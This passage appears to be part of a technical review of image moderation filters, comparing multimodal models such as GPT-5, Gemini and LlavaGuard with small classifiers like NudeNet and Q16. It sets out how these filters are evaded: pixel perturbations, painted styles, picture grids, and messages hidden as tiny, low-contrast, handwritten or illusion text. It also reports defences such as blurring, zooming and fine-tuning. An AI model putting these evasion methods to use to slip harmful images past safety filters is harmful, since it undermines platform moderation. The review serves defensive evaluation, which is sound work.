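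Averages also understate the danger from an attacker who has the model's weights and can try all three methods, keeping whichever works. A filter's robust accuracy therefore cannot be higher than its lowest score in the table, which is 46% for LLaVA, 16% for InstructBLIP and 0.2% or less for each conventional classifier.

LLaVA performed worst under random noise, changing its verdict on 5.5% of the pictures, while the conventional classifiers changed almost none. A second run on unaltered pictures would show whether the noise caused this, since a model that generates text can sometimes answer the same question differently. The noise was also extremely faint, and much heavier noise defeated all three commercial services fairly often in the 2026 test. Near-perfect scores in UnsafeBench therefore do not mean that a classifier can withstand the noise an uploader might add.

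The samples mixed safe and unsafe pictures, so these figures are not evasion rates. Each filter was also tested on its own sample, so a filter that classified only the easy pictures correctly would have an easier test.

Qu and colleagues conclude that filters built on large pretrained models are more robust than small networks trained from scratch. The single-step results support this. NudeNet, the only one of the seven classifiers trained from scratch, kept 10.5% of its correct answers, while the four built on CLIP kept 50% to 71%. Under PGD, however, all five fell to about zero, so pretraining on CLIP's scale seems to protect a classifier only from crude attacks.

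Most filters were less robust on AI-generated pictures. MultiHeaded's average robustness fell the most, from 0.507 to 0.408, even though it was trained on such pictures. Only InstructBLIP's average rose. The conventional classifiers tended to be less confident about AI-generated pictures, so a perturbation didn't have to shift their scores as far to change the classification.

### Signs of a weak attack on the multimodal models

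The PGD results give reason to doubt that LLaVA is as robust as it looks. PGD repeats the single-step attack with smaller steps, so it should do much more damage. It did against the conventional classifiers, cutting MultiHeaded's robust accuracy from 0.707 to 0.001, but up to 100 steps cut LLaVA's only from 0.784 to 0.712. DeepFool was more effective than PGD against both multimodal models, although it was less effective against every conventional classifier. These results are consistent with PGD having trouble finding good perturbations for models that generate text.

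The attack's difficulties may have come from how these models reach a verdict. The attack pushed the model towards a particular written answer, but a second, smaller language model decided whether the actual reply meant safe or unsafe. A perturbation could therefore make the target wording more likely without changing the verdict. It could also work for one wording of the instruction and fail for another.

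*PDA* (2026), which presents a defence for multimodal models, describes a similar problem. The defence rewords questions at random, so an ordinary PGD attack that considers only one wording may be poorly suited to it. The paper therefore includes attacks adapted to the defence. UnsafeBench changed the attack's target for multimodal models but did not adapt the attack as fully.

LLaVA's design is another reason for doubt. It receives pictures through a CLIP encoder, and PGD broke all four conventional classifiers built on CLIP. If an attacker can make CLIP's output for an unsafe picture resemble its output for a safe one, the language model has little other information with which to correct the error.

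Some of LLaVA's advantage could still be real. Its language model receives CLIP's output for every patch of the image, while small classifiers usually receive a single summary. Changing hundreds of outputs consistently may be harder. A filter that takes more computing time to attack also gives some protection against attackers with limited resources. UnsafeBench cannot separate these effects from those of a poorly fitted attack.

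### PerspectiveVision and fine-tuned filters

Qu and colleagues also built their own filter, PerspectiveVision, by fine-tuning LLaVA on 80% of their dataset. The operator chooses which of the 11 categories apply. In some training examples, they removed the category that an unsafe picture belonged to and changed the correct answer to "safe", much as the LlavaGuard group did with its policies.

PerspectiveVision had an F1 of 0.844 on the remaining 20% of the data. Its average F1 on five other datasets was 0.836, close to GPT-4V's 0.830. Its robust accuracy was far higher than LLaVA's. It averaged 0.952 on the held-out pictures, with 0.986 under random noise, 0.960 under the single-step attack, 0.926 under PGD and 0.936 under DeepFool. On a separate set of AI-generated pictures, it averaged 0.912.

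This is a surprisingly large gain for a filter whose training, as described, contained no perturbed pictures. Fine-tuning may have widened the gap between the two answers, so that the same small perturbation could no longer close it. In that case, a stronger attack would still succeed. Qu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on CLIP with the same data, but they report robustness only for PerspectiveVision. Attacking these classifiers too would have shown how much of the difference in robustness came from the training data and how much from the language model.

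Later work suggests that fine-tuned multimodal filters are much easier to attack than these scores imply. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, LlavaGuard, its sister model QwenGuard and ShieldVLM. They tried to make the filters flag harmless pictures, which could frustrate users until an operator switches the filter off. They used each filter's weights to compute perturbations for 200 everyday photographs.

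The strongest method succeeded 92% to 99% of the time when the picture came with text the method had been prepared for, and 70% to 86% of the time when it came with a new request. The first range is more relevant to evasion because someone trying to get a picture past a filter usually writes the accompanying text too.

Even under the tighter of their two limits, these attacks could change pixels by about three times as much as those in UnsafeBench, and they ran for up to 20 times as many steps. The comparison with PerspectiveVision is therefore inexact. But LlavaGuard has a similar design and purpose, and the attack succeeded on it at least 96% of the time with prepared text, so a filter that gives its verdict in words is still vulnerable to an attack tailored to it.

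Shi and colleagues did not test the opposite attack, in which a prohibited picture passes as safe, but Meta did for Llama Guard 3 Vision. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that PGD perturbations raised the share of harmful content that the filter misclassified from 21% to 70%. If the filter still missed everything it had missed before, it no longer caught about 62% of the harmful content it had previously caught.

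Shi and colleagues tested four filters and found that a perturbation computed for one fooled another at most 3.7% of the time. They attribute this to the filters' different vision encoders. A platform can therefore gain a good deal of protection by keeping its weights private, particularly those of the encoder.

Ordinary image processing helped much less. JPEG compression of the perturbed images reduced the attack success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78% to 71%, and the better of two blurring methods reduced it to 61%. Recompressing or smoothing every upload therefore cannot be relied on to remove optimised perturbations.

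### Encoders trained to resist perturbations

If the encoder is the weak point, retraining it should help both small classifiers and multimodal filters. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on pornography in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. Their filter compares the encoder's output for a new image with its outputs for 1,500 labelled images (500 each of neutral, suggestive and pornographic) and assigns the label of the closest match, so it needs no trained classifier.

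With an ordinary CLIP encoder, this simple filter recognised 91.6% of unaltered pornographic pictures, but only 4.2% after the researchers perturbed them to look safe to the encoder. With DreamSim, which combines three encoders and was tuned to match human judgements of similarity, the recognition rate fell from 95.6% to 5.4%. Combining several encoders evidently gives little protection when the attacker can use the gradients of all of them.

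The robust encoder began as an ordinary CLIP model and then went through adversarial training, in which a model practises on perturbed pictures. For each training picture x, the method looks for the encoder φ that solves

minimise over φ: the maximum over Δ of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + Δ)‖².

The inner part finds the perturbation that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder φ_orig's output for the clean picture. The outer part adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. The training needs no labels, and here it used ImageNet photographs, not pornography. Because the new encoder's output stays close to the original's, developers can also use the new encoder in a multimodal model built around CLIP.

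With the robust encoder, the filter recognised 92.2% of unaltered pornographic pictures and 75.0% of perturbed ones. Croce and colleagues checked that a weak attack did not explain this robustness. More steps did not reduce robustness much in their main tests, an attack that uses no gradients was no more effective, and large enough perturbations brought robust accuracy to zero, as expected. UnsafeBench reports no comparable checks for its multimodal models.

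They ran a second comparison with LAION's detector, this time with only two labels, safe and unsafe.

| | Unsafe pictures recognised, unaltered | Unsafe pictures recognised, perturbed | Harmless pictures flagged, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 1.8% |
| Closest match, ordinary CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Closest match, robust CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 7.8% |
| LAION's detector with robust CLIP | 99.8% | 91.0% | 10.4% |

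The attack on LAION's detector used only the public CLIP encoder, not the classifier built on it. It got most of the pictures past the detector, so keeping the classifier private offers limited protection when the encoder is public. An attacker who also knew the classifier could get every picture through.

Adding the robust encoder to LAION's detector raised the false positive rate on unaltered pictures from 1.8% to 10.4%, a very large increase for a platform where most uploads are harmless. The small collection of labelled pictures may explain part of this, since ordinary CLIP with the closest-match method also flagged more harmless pictures than LAION's detector did. The robust encoders were also less accurate than the originals at general object recognition.

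Google's obfuscation benchmark suggests that this kind of training will not help against the alterations ordinary uploaders use, and Croce and colleagues tested only small pixel changes.

### Painted styles and picture grids

UnsafeBench includes a smaller experiment on ordinary changes of style and layout. Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the AI-generated pictures that filters misjudged were in artistic styles, and many were grids of smaller pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they started with 40 real photographs, half sexual and half violent. NudeNet and LAION's detector had recognised the sexual ones, and Q16 had recognised the violent ones.

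The researchers used an image generator to repaint each photograph as an oil painting at six strengths, and also made grids of four, nine and sixteen smaller pictures. After they removed cases where the repainting altered the content, 17 photographs and 153 variations remained. The classifiers' accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and as the grids contained more pictures.

Resizing probably explains the effect of the grids. When a four-by-four grid is resized to 224 pixels across, each picture in it is only 56 pixels wide. Painting changes textures and colours but keeps the main shapes, so it should reduce accuracy most in classifiers that rely on the look of real skin or blood.

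The experiment is too small to give reliable rates. With 17 photographs, each one changes the result by about six percentage points. The researchers also chose only photographs that the classifiers got right, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. More importantly for the comparison, they did not include a multimodal model.

Results for drawings suggest that general models may handle unfamiliar styles better. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) compared several multimodal models with older networks and services from Amazon and Microsoft at recognising nudity in sketches. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 95.4%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash at 95.2%. This is consistent with their pretraining, which probably included many drawings. But the test did not compare a photograph with a sketch of the same scene, so it does not measure how much accuracy drops when the style changes.

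### Harmless surroundings

A prohibited subject can also be harder to detect when it is only part of a larger scene. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 prohibited pictures with varied surroundings for *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*. They found that most filters easily recognise a nude person in an empty scene but may miss one in a group of dressed people.

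The tested classifiers, which included GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual pictures. The choice of filter therefore matters a great deal for these pictures, but the range alone does not show whether specialised or general filters did worse.

This weakness appears without anyone altering the finished picture, unlike fragility to noise or colour changes. The prohibited part makes up less of the evidence, and the rest of the scene looks innocent. Neither design has an obvious advantage. A detector like the current NudeNet already searches for individual exposed body parts, and a general filter might do better if asked about every person in the picture.

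### Pictures from recent image generators

In *RISE* (September 2026), Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues compared filters on pictures from recent image generators to find out which filters agreed with people about whether a picture broke the rules. For nudity, people labelled 64 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and found 21 explicit violations. The other 43 included borderline cases. The counts of flagged pictures in the last column were calculated from the published precision and recall.

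| Nudity from GPT-Image-2 | Recall | Violations caught, out of 21 | Other pictures flagged, out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 15 | 7 |
| LAION's detector | 0.57 | 12 | 7 |
| NudeNet | 0.24 | 5 | 2 |
| Q16 | 0.19 | 4 | 1 |
| InternVL2 | 0.95 | 20 | about 40 |

Gemini caught three times as many violations as NudeNet. The sample is small, but the 95% intervals for recall (about 50% to 86% for Gemini and 11% to 45% for NudeNet) do not overlap. Q16's low recall is less informative because UnsafeBench lists sexual content as outside Q16's scope.

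LAION's detector, a small classifier from 2022, did almost as well as Gemini. It caught three fewer violations with the same number of false flags, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other general model, the open multimodal InternVL2, had the highest recall only because it flagged nearly everything. On this set, it was less useful than LAION's detector, the best small classifier.

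Results for other generators were much less even. Gemini caught 70% of the nudity violations in DALL·E 3 images, while LAION's detector caught 11% and NudeNet 8%. On Leonardo.ai images, LAION's detector caught 95% and Gemini 76%, though a larger share of Gemini's flags were correct. Across all five generators in the study, Gemini caught between 70% and 91% of nudity violations, and LAION's detector between 11% and 95%. The general model's main advantage here may be its consistency across generators, which an average over all images would hide.

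The comparison probably favours Gemini. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave it detailed written criteria, revised after they looked at its mistakes, and chose its threshold using human labels. For the older classifiers, they used thresholds from earlier papers. Gemini's scores also guided the search that produced many of the images and helped determine which images people labelled in the main nudity set. Violations that Gemini scored low were therefore less likely to enter the sample, which would raise its measured recall.

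The test images were also unusually hard for every filter, because the commercial generators' own safeguards blocked many obvious violations. NudeNet's recall of 0.24 is therefore not a reliable estimate of its recall on ordinary pornographic uploads.

Q16, the older classifier, sometimes did better than Gemini on self-injury. Of 100 pictures from Google's Nano Banana 2, 64 were violations, and Q16 caught 86% of them while Gemini caught 58%. Gemini's flags were more often correct, with a precision of 0.93 against 0.73, but Q16 had the higher F1. On graphic violence from GPT-Image-2, both caught all 20 violations, but Q16 also wrongly flagged about 50 of the other 59 pictures, while Gemini wrongly flagged about 20.

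Newer general models did not always perform better. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested several on 582 pictures, 216 of which were explicit sexual violations, and had each model score them from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 84% of the violations, GPT-5.4 caught 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 30%. Almost all the pictures Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged were violations, which suggests that its scores were conservative. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the share it caught to 70%.

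The threshold mattered just as much for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose recall fell from 84% at a threshold of 0.7 to 39% at 0.8. Nearly half of the violations therefore scored between 0.7 and 0.8, where a slight change to the image or an update to the model could change whether the model flags them. A platform using such a model as a filter would need to check how its scores are distributed before choosing a threshold.

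General models can also refuse to answer, which small classifiers do not do. GPT-4.1 refused to judge 242 of the 582 pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261. In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues counted a refusal as an unsafe verdict, on the grounds that the picture had triggered the model's own safeguards. A platform that instead lets pictures through when it receives no verdict would miss every unsafe picture the model refused to judge.

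## Words and symbols disguised in images

A picture can break a platform's rules through a message it contains, such as a threat, a slur or a hate symbol. Nobody needs to hide a threat from a nudity classifier, because it doesn't read text. But platforms expect a general filter to read and interpret the words in a picture, so uploaders have a reason to disguise them in ways that people can read but the filter can't. The disguised text or symbol is itself the prohibited content, unlike an ordinary overlay, which obscures other content that is prohibited.

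### Failing to read and failing to interpret

A filter can miss a message at two stages. It may fail to read the message, so that the language part of the model never receives the words. Or it may read the words correctly and fail to interpret them, for example because a threat looks like part of an ordinary receipt. Suppose a filter reads the message in a share r of the pictures and flags a share i of those. It may also flag a share u of the pictures whose message it did not read. Then

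share flagged = r × i + (1 − r) × u.

Better vision raises r, and a better grasp of harmful language raises i. The last term covers images flagged for some other reason, such as a suspicious-looking style.

Researchers can separate reading from reasoning by presenting the same content in different forms. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compares a model's answers from plain text, from a picture of the text, and from a transcript of the picture that the model made in a separate first pass. If the answers from the transcript are as good as those from plain text, the model could read the words but had trouble reading and reasoning at once. On knowledge questions in *VISTA-Bench* (2026), the average accuracy of 18 models was 15.2 percentage points lower when the text came as a picture, and adding a separate text reader did not close the gap. Both studies used general tasks, not moderation.

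A filter that read the text in images perfectly would still not catch every disguised message. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) contains 5,002 disguised texts that got past moderation on real platforms until users reported them. These texts used coded wording and altered spelling, without any pictures.

### SmuggleBench

The main test of disguised messages is SmuggleBench, a set of 1,700 images from *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gathered roughly a million candidate images from the web, clustered them by computer, and had experts sort the clusters into nine categories of disguise. They took 1,100 of the test images from online communities that practise evasion and generated the other 600.

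Three people checked every image, and the team kept only those where at least two agreed on the message. Illegible text therefore can't explain a model's failure. But the annotators were looking for a message, so the check does not show how many users would notice one while scrolling.

Each model had to write out any text in the image, then label the image safe or unsafe. The attack success rate here is calculated over all test images, and the text extraction rate is the share of images for which the model's reply contained every character of the harmful message.

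| Disguise | Images | GPT-5: passed as safe | GPT-5: text extracted | Gemini 2.5 Pro: passed as safe | Gemini 2.5 Pro: text extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | 200 | 98.0% | 18.2% | 80.0% | 40.2% |
| Partly covered text | 200 | 98.9% | 9.7% | 82.9% | 22.7% |
| Low-contrast text | 200 | 99.5% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 5.5% |
| Handwriting | 200 | 95.4% | 15.8% | 60.8% | 44.4% |
| Artistic or distorted lettering | 200 | 100% | 11.1% | 91.0% | 21.1% |
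| Illusions (text formed by a generated scene) | 400 | 99.5% | 0.3% | 98.8% | 1.8% |
| Harmful text among masses of other text | 100 | 98.0% | 42.3% | 84.0% | 62.6% |
| Harmful text styled as an everyday object | 100 | 99.0% | 58.0% | 87.0% | 72.0% |
| Message split across the picture | 100 | 99.0% | 35.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% |

GPT-5 passed an average of 98.6% of the images as safe across the nine groups, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84.5%. The smallest version of the open model Qwen3-VL passed 91.9%, and the largest passed 90.4% despite having nearly 30 times as many parameters.

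Li and colleagues conclude that the first six disguises stop the models from reading the text, while the last three stop them from interpreting it. The extraction rates broadly fit this. GPT-5 extracted the text from an average of 9.9% of images in the first six groups and 45.1% in the last three, and Gemini from 22.6% and 64.2%. In the last three groups, GPT-5 still let through 98.7% of the images and Gemini 83.7%.

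For GPT-5, though, reading was probably not the only obstacle in the first six groups. It extracted the text from 9.9% of those images but flagged only 1.5%. Even if it had read every image it flagged, it flagged only about 15% of the images it read. Better vision alone might therefore not have helped it much. By contrast, Gemini extracted 44.4% of the handwritten messages and flagged 39.2% of the images, so it may have flagged most of what it could read.

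These calculations depend on the extraction rate, a rough measure of reading that checks only whether the right characters appear somewhere in the reply, in any order. All the letters of "kill" occur in "milk", and a long English transcript contains nearly the whole alphabet, so the rate probably overstates how often models found the harmful phrase among a lot of other text. It can also understate how often they did, because a single missing character counts as a failure even if the model understood the phrase.

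The study did not report how the models judged the same messages in plain type, which is a larger gap in the evidence. If GPT-5 had passed 60% of them undisguised, the disguises would account for only about 39 points of its 98.6% pass rate.

Newer models did little better in an additional test on about a tenth of the images. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 82.4% as safe, the lowest rate of more than two dozen models. Gemini 3 Pro was next at 83.2%, and Grok 4 passed 87.9%. The sample is too small for the differences between these three to mean much. Versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering passed more images than the standard versions at all four model sizes. Apparently nobody has published SmuggleBench results for the leading models of late 2026.

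### Two remedies

Li and colleagues first tried a more detailed instruction, asking the largest Qwen3-VL to look for strange textures and tiny details, transcribe all text, and consider hidden meanings before deciding. The attack success rate fell from 90.4% to 83.2%, while the false positive rate on 1,700 harmless web pictures rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. Attack success fell most on split messages, from 91% to 76%. It stayed at 99% on illusions, because the model can't reason about words it hasn't detected.

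Training had a much larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B on half of the disguised images and half of the harmless ones, then tested it on the rest. The attack success rate fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, and the false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 8.2%.

The model's reading improved much less. Its average extraction rate rose from 24.8% to 34.9%, which is why Li and colleagues suspect that it mostly learned the style of the test images. The clearest evidence is the low-contrast group, where the trained model flagged 75.5% of images but extracted the text from only 4.6%. It must therefore have flagged at least 74% of the images it had not read.

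The harmful messages used in training were all disguised, while the harmless pictures were ordinary images from the web, so a model could get most labels right by recognising a disguise. The model may instead have partly detected the harmful words without being able to write them out. Testing it on harmless words in the same disguises would show which explanation is right.

If the model did learn style, it may wrongly flag handwritten notes and posters with ornate lettering. The false positive rate could then be well above 8.2% on a platform where such pictures are common. The model might also miss a new disguise, because the training and test images came from the same nine groups.

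### The cost for a million uploads

The table applies the measured rates to a million uploads, of which 1,000 are disguised harmful images. It assumes that the nine disguises are equally common among these images.

| | Harmful images caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Qwen3-VL, standard instruction | 96 | about 15,000 |
| Largest Qwen3-VL, step-by-step instruction | 168 | about 42,000 |
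| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before fine-tuning | 50 | about 16,000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after fine-tuning | 865 | about 82,000 |

Fine-tuning adds 815 catches and about 66,000 false alarms, or 81 false alarms for each additional catch. The step-by-step instruction does worse, adding about 375 false alarms for each additional catch. A reviewer who needs ten seconds per picture would take about 183 hours to check the extra false alarms from fine-tuning.

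The result depends heavily on how common disguised messages are. If 10,000 pictures per million contained one, instead of 1,000, fine-tuning would add only about eight false alarms for each extra message caught. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because the test after fine-tuning used only about 850 harmless pictures. The true rate for pictures of that kind could plausibly be between 6.5% and 10%.

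### Hateful messages in generated scenes

Illusions were the hardest SmuggleBench group to read. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the one behind UnsafeBench, had already studied them using both classifiers and multimodal models. The team used an image generator to combine 62 hateful words, phrases and symbols with 30 harmless scenes, so that the light and dark areas of each scene form the message when seen from a distance. Three annotators judged that 1,571 of the 1,860 pictures contained a recognisable message. They noticed it at once in 1,031 and needed an aid, such as a blurred or shrunken copy, for the other 540.

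The researchers tested six classifiers and nine multimodal models on these pictures and on images that showed the messages openly. The table lists some of these systems and the share of images each one flagged. The figures for the multimodal models are averages over three instructions, two of which told the model to look for hidden patterns.

| Share flagged | Words, shown openly | Words, hidden | Symbols, shown openly | Symbols, hidden |
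|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 65.2% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |

Nearly all the systems failed on the hidden messages, including those that annotators had noticed immediately. Among these more visible messages, GPT-4o flagged 5.3% of the images with words and 4.0% of the images with symbols. Omni-moderation's results are little evidence of how disguise affects detection, because it does not check images for hate, which also affected its results on Hateful Memes.

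GPT-4o's perfect scores on the open messages are misleading because the researchers had used GPT-4o to choose the messages, dropping those it did not classify as hateful. Gemini 2's scores are a fairer measure of how well a multimodal model recognised open messages.

Q16's lead on hidden messages is also uncertain, because the test measured only how often hateful pictures were flagged. Q16 may have reacted to the scenery rather than the hidden messages, and in one of the RISE tests it wrongly flagged most of the pictures that broke no rule. The best result for a multimodal model is doubtful for the same reason. The open model LLaVA-Next flagged 10.2% of the hidden words when given a step-by-step instruction, but only 8.7% of plainly visible words when given shorter instructions.

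Qu and colleagues then hid single digits in scenes and asked the models what the images showed. GPT-4o named the digit 7.4% of the time and Gemini 2 did so 9.5% of the time. These errors were failures to read the digits, since every model can recognise an ordinary digit and no policy forbids naming one.

### Why blurring can reveal a message

Qu and colleagues traced the problem to the vision encoder. CLIP's outputs for the illusions clustered by scene, regardless of the hidden message. The captions in its training data usually describe the most obvious objects in a picture, so training on them did little to make it detect hidden messages.

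*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in newer models, using 300 images of harmless text. Each image had one phrase in sharp outlines and another in soft shading behind it. At 512 by 512 pixels, people read 96.3% of the shaded phrases. None of the six models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read more than 1%, even when the instruction explained where to look. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels removed the outlines, and the models then read 93.7% to 100% of the shaded phrases. The models could evidently recognise the letters, but the sharper detail had interfered. The test used only one style of lettering.

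This suggests a simple defence, which Qu and colleagues had already tried on the hateful illusions. Blurring a picture and then increasing its contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. It helped both the general model and the small classifier, as one would expect if the same fine detail interfered with both.

Tiny text needs to be enlarged rather than blurred. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) reports that dividing real photographs into up to nine enlarged sections raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for recent Claude and Gemini models. To catch both kinds of disguise, a platform would have to check blurred and enlarged versions of each upload, just as it would have to check rotated versions to catch rotated images.

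A separate tool can also recover the message before the model processes it. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to extract the hidden layer from a generated scene and passed the result to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The share of hidden words that the model read rose from 2.6% to 61.6%, and the share of hidden shapes it recognised from 6.3% to 60.2%. Processing time increased by only about 5%. Reading can therefore improve greatly without changing the part of the system that interprets the words. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) instead trains the multimodal model itself to read such text from the original picture.

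The recovery network helped the model recognise only 4.8% of the shapes in scenes made with one different generator set-up. Accuracy fell by 31.8 percentage points when Liu and colleagues replaced real hidden words with anagrams, which suggests the model was partly guessing familiar words. Coded slang may therefore be harder to recover than ordinary vocabulary.

These improvements in reading don't measure how many harmless pictures a platform would flag. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, measured false alarms on illusions that contained only digits. With simple filters such as blurring, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless pictures) was at most about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their specialised detector, which compares seven versions of each picture with a library of known hateful messages, reached 93.2%. It caught about 96%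 of the hateful illusions and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones, but did worse on unfamiliar families of symbols.

Qu and colleagues also trained a specialised classifier by fine-tuning CLIP on hateful illusions and about 1,500 harmless ones. It caught 94.7% of the hateful illusions in the test set, and 93.1% of the images it flagged were hateful. Because of the harmless illusions, neither detector could succeed by recognising the illusion style alone. The SmuggleBench training lacked this safeguard. It is unknown how often either detector would flag ordinary photographs.

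### Compared with the systems platforms used before

Most of these failures reflect the limits of a new ability rather than a loss of robustness. A platform that replaces a nudity classifier with a general filter will not miss more disguised threats, because the classifier never caught any. Even GPT-5's catch rate of about 1.4% on SmuggleBench is an improvement on zero. The risk is that the platform sees hate speech listed in the filter's policies, assumes the filter covers it, and drops other checks.

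A platform could lose robustness by replacing an existing system for text in pictures with a general-purpose filter. Such a system might use a dedicated text reader that passes the words to a text filter. A text reader trained on small type and handwriting might outperform GPT-5 on those groups, although coded wording could still get past the text filter. SmuggleBench tested neither a dedicated text reader nor any specialised classifier, so it can't show whether replacing one would improve or reduce robustness. *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (2026) warns that existing specialised detectors for harmful memes also have a weakness, because they rely on text that may be missing or deliberately obscured.

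Only the study of hateful illusions compared both types of filter on the same disguised messages, and its results depend on which specialised classifier Gemini 2 is compared with. Gemini 2 flagged more messages than Microsoft's multimodal service, whether the messages were open or hidden. It also flagged more open messages than Q16, but far fewer hidden ones. Q16 may not have detected far more of the hidden messages, however, if many of its flags had nothing to do with the message.

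## Does covering more policies cost robustness?

None of the comparisons so far isolates policy coverage, because the filters also differed in other ways, such as pretraining and training data. In theory, adding categories makes a filter easier to evade because all the categories share one limit on false alarms. A larger model can compensate by separating unsafe pictures from harmless ones more clearly. The extra separation it would need is simple to calculate, but apparently nobody has measured whether real general filters achieve it.

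### How extra categories could weaken a filter

A platform can tolerate only so many false alarms, because reviewers have limited time and users resent losing harmless pictures. Suppose it accepts a false positive rate of 1%. With a nudity classifier, the nudity check can account for the whole 1%. A filter that also looks for weapons, hate and self-harm can wrongly flag a harmless picture in four ways, so the operator must raise the thresholds to keep the total at 1%. The scores of unsafe pictures then exceed the thresholds by less, so a weaker alteration is enough to get them through.

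Covering more policies may also leave fewer training examples for each one. LlavaGuard has 4,571 training examples, or about 500 for each of its nine categories, counting safe examples. With the same labelling budget, a team building a filter for one category could have collected nine times as many examples of it. The shortage is probably worst for rare kinds of harm. Self-harm was the easiest category to get past OpenAI's filter in the 2026 commercial test, but OpenAI has not published enough to show whether a shortage of training images was the reason.

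Adding categories to a filter that reads a written policy also lengthens its instructions, and a language model can overlook a rule in a long text or confuse two similar ones. Rules can conflict too. For example, a policy may ban nudity but permit it in art and medical pictures. The filter may then allow a pornographic picture that has been altered to look like an art photograph. A classifier trained only to detect exposed bodies does not apply such exceptions, so it cannot make this mistake.

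Many benchmarks would miss such problems. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing tests assume each item breaks only one rule and the rules never change. Its own benchmark includes content that breaks several rules at once and rules that vary with context.

### How extra categories could strengthen it

Learning several categories can teach a model better cues than skin colour. Skin colour is not enough to distinguish pornography from surgery, wounds and wrestling, and the cues the model learns instead may still work if the image's colours are changed. Large models probably get much of this benefit from pretraining, though, and a specialised classifier built on the same encoder would get it too.

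Overlapping categories offer another protection. A picture of an injured person holding a knife might count as violence, self-harm and a weapon. An uploader who alters the picture has to lower only one score to get it past a specialised violence classifier, but a general filter might keep flagging it until all three scores have fallen. The overlap helps less if the scores fall together, which is likely when they all depend on one vision encoder and the alteration corrupts that encoder's output.

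### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Each category has its own score. For harmless pictures, the score follows N(0,1), a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For unsafe pictures in that category, it follows N(4,1). An alteration lowers every unsafe picture's score by 1, and the platform holds the total false positive rate at 1%. If m is the mean score of the unsafe pictures and t is the threshold, then

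recall = Φ(m − t)

attack success rate = 1 − Φ(m − 1 − t) / Φ(m − t),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The attack success rate here counts only pictures that the filter flagged before the alteration.

A filter with one category has a 1% false positive rate at a threshold of 2.33. It flags 95% of the unsafe pictures before alteration and 75% afterwards, so the attack success rate is 21%.

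With k categories whose false alarms are independent, each category can have a false positive rate of only a, where

1 − (1 − a)^k = 0.01.

For eleven categories, a is 0.091% and the threshold rises to 3.12. Recall falls to 81% and the attack success rate more than doubles, to 44%. But if the broader model also separates unsafe pictures better, so that their scores follow N(5,1), recall is 97% and the attack success rate is 16%, both better than for the one-category filter.

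| Total false positive rate of 1% | 1 category | 2 categories | 11 categories | 26 categories | 11 categories, better separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of unsafe pictures | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Threshold | 2.33 | 2.57 | 3.12 | 3.36 | 3.12 |
| Recall before alteration | 95% | 92% | 81% | 74% | 97% |
| Recall after alteration | 75% | 66% | 45% | 36% | 81% |
| Attack success rate | 21% | 28% | 44% | 51% | 16% |

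The first few extra categories reduce robustness the most. Going from one category to two raises the attack success rate by 7 percentage points, about as much as going from 11 categories to 26. High scores are so rare among harmless pictures that raising the threshold slightly removes a large share of the remaining false alarms.

Recall and attack success both depend only on the gap between m and t, so the broader model matches the narrower one on both if its separation m increases as much as its threshold t does. The required increase is 0.79 for eleven categories, about a fifth of the original separation, and 1.04 for 26. A gain of this size would be hard to see in some common statistics. In the eleven-category case, for example, the AUC would rise only from 0.998 to 0.9997.

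A broader model could also compensate by being less sensitive to the alteration. If the alteration lowered the eleven-category filter's scores by 0.5 instead of 1, the attack success rate against it would be 20%, even without better separation. It would still catch fewer altered pictures than the one-category filter (65% against 75%), because its recall on unaltered pictures would remain at 81%.

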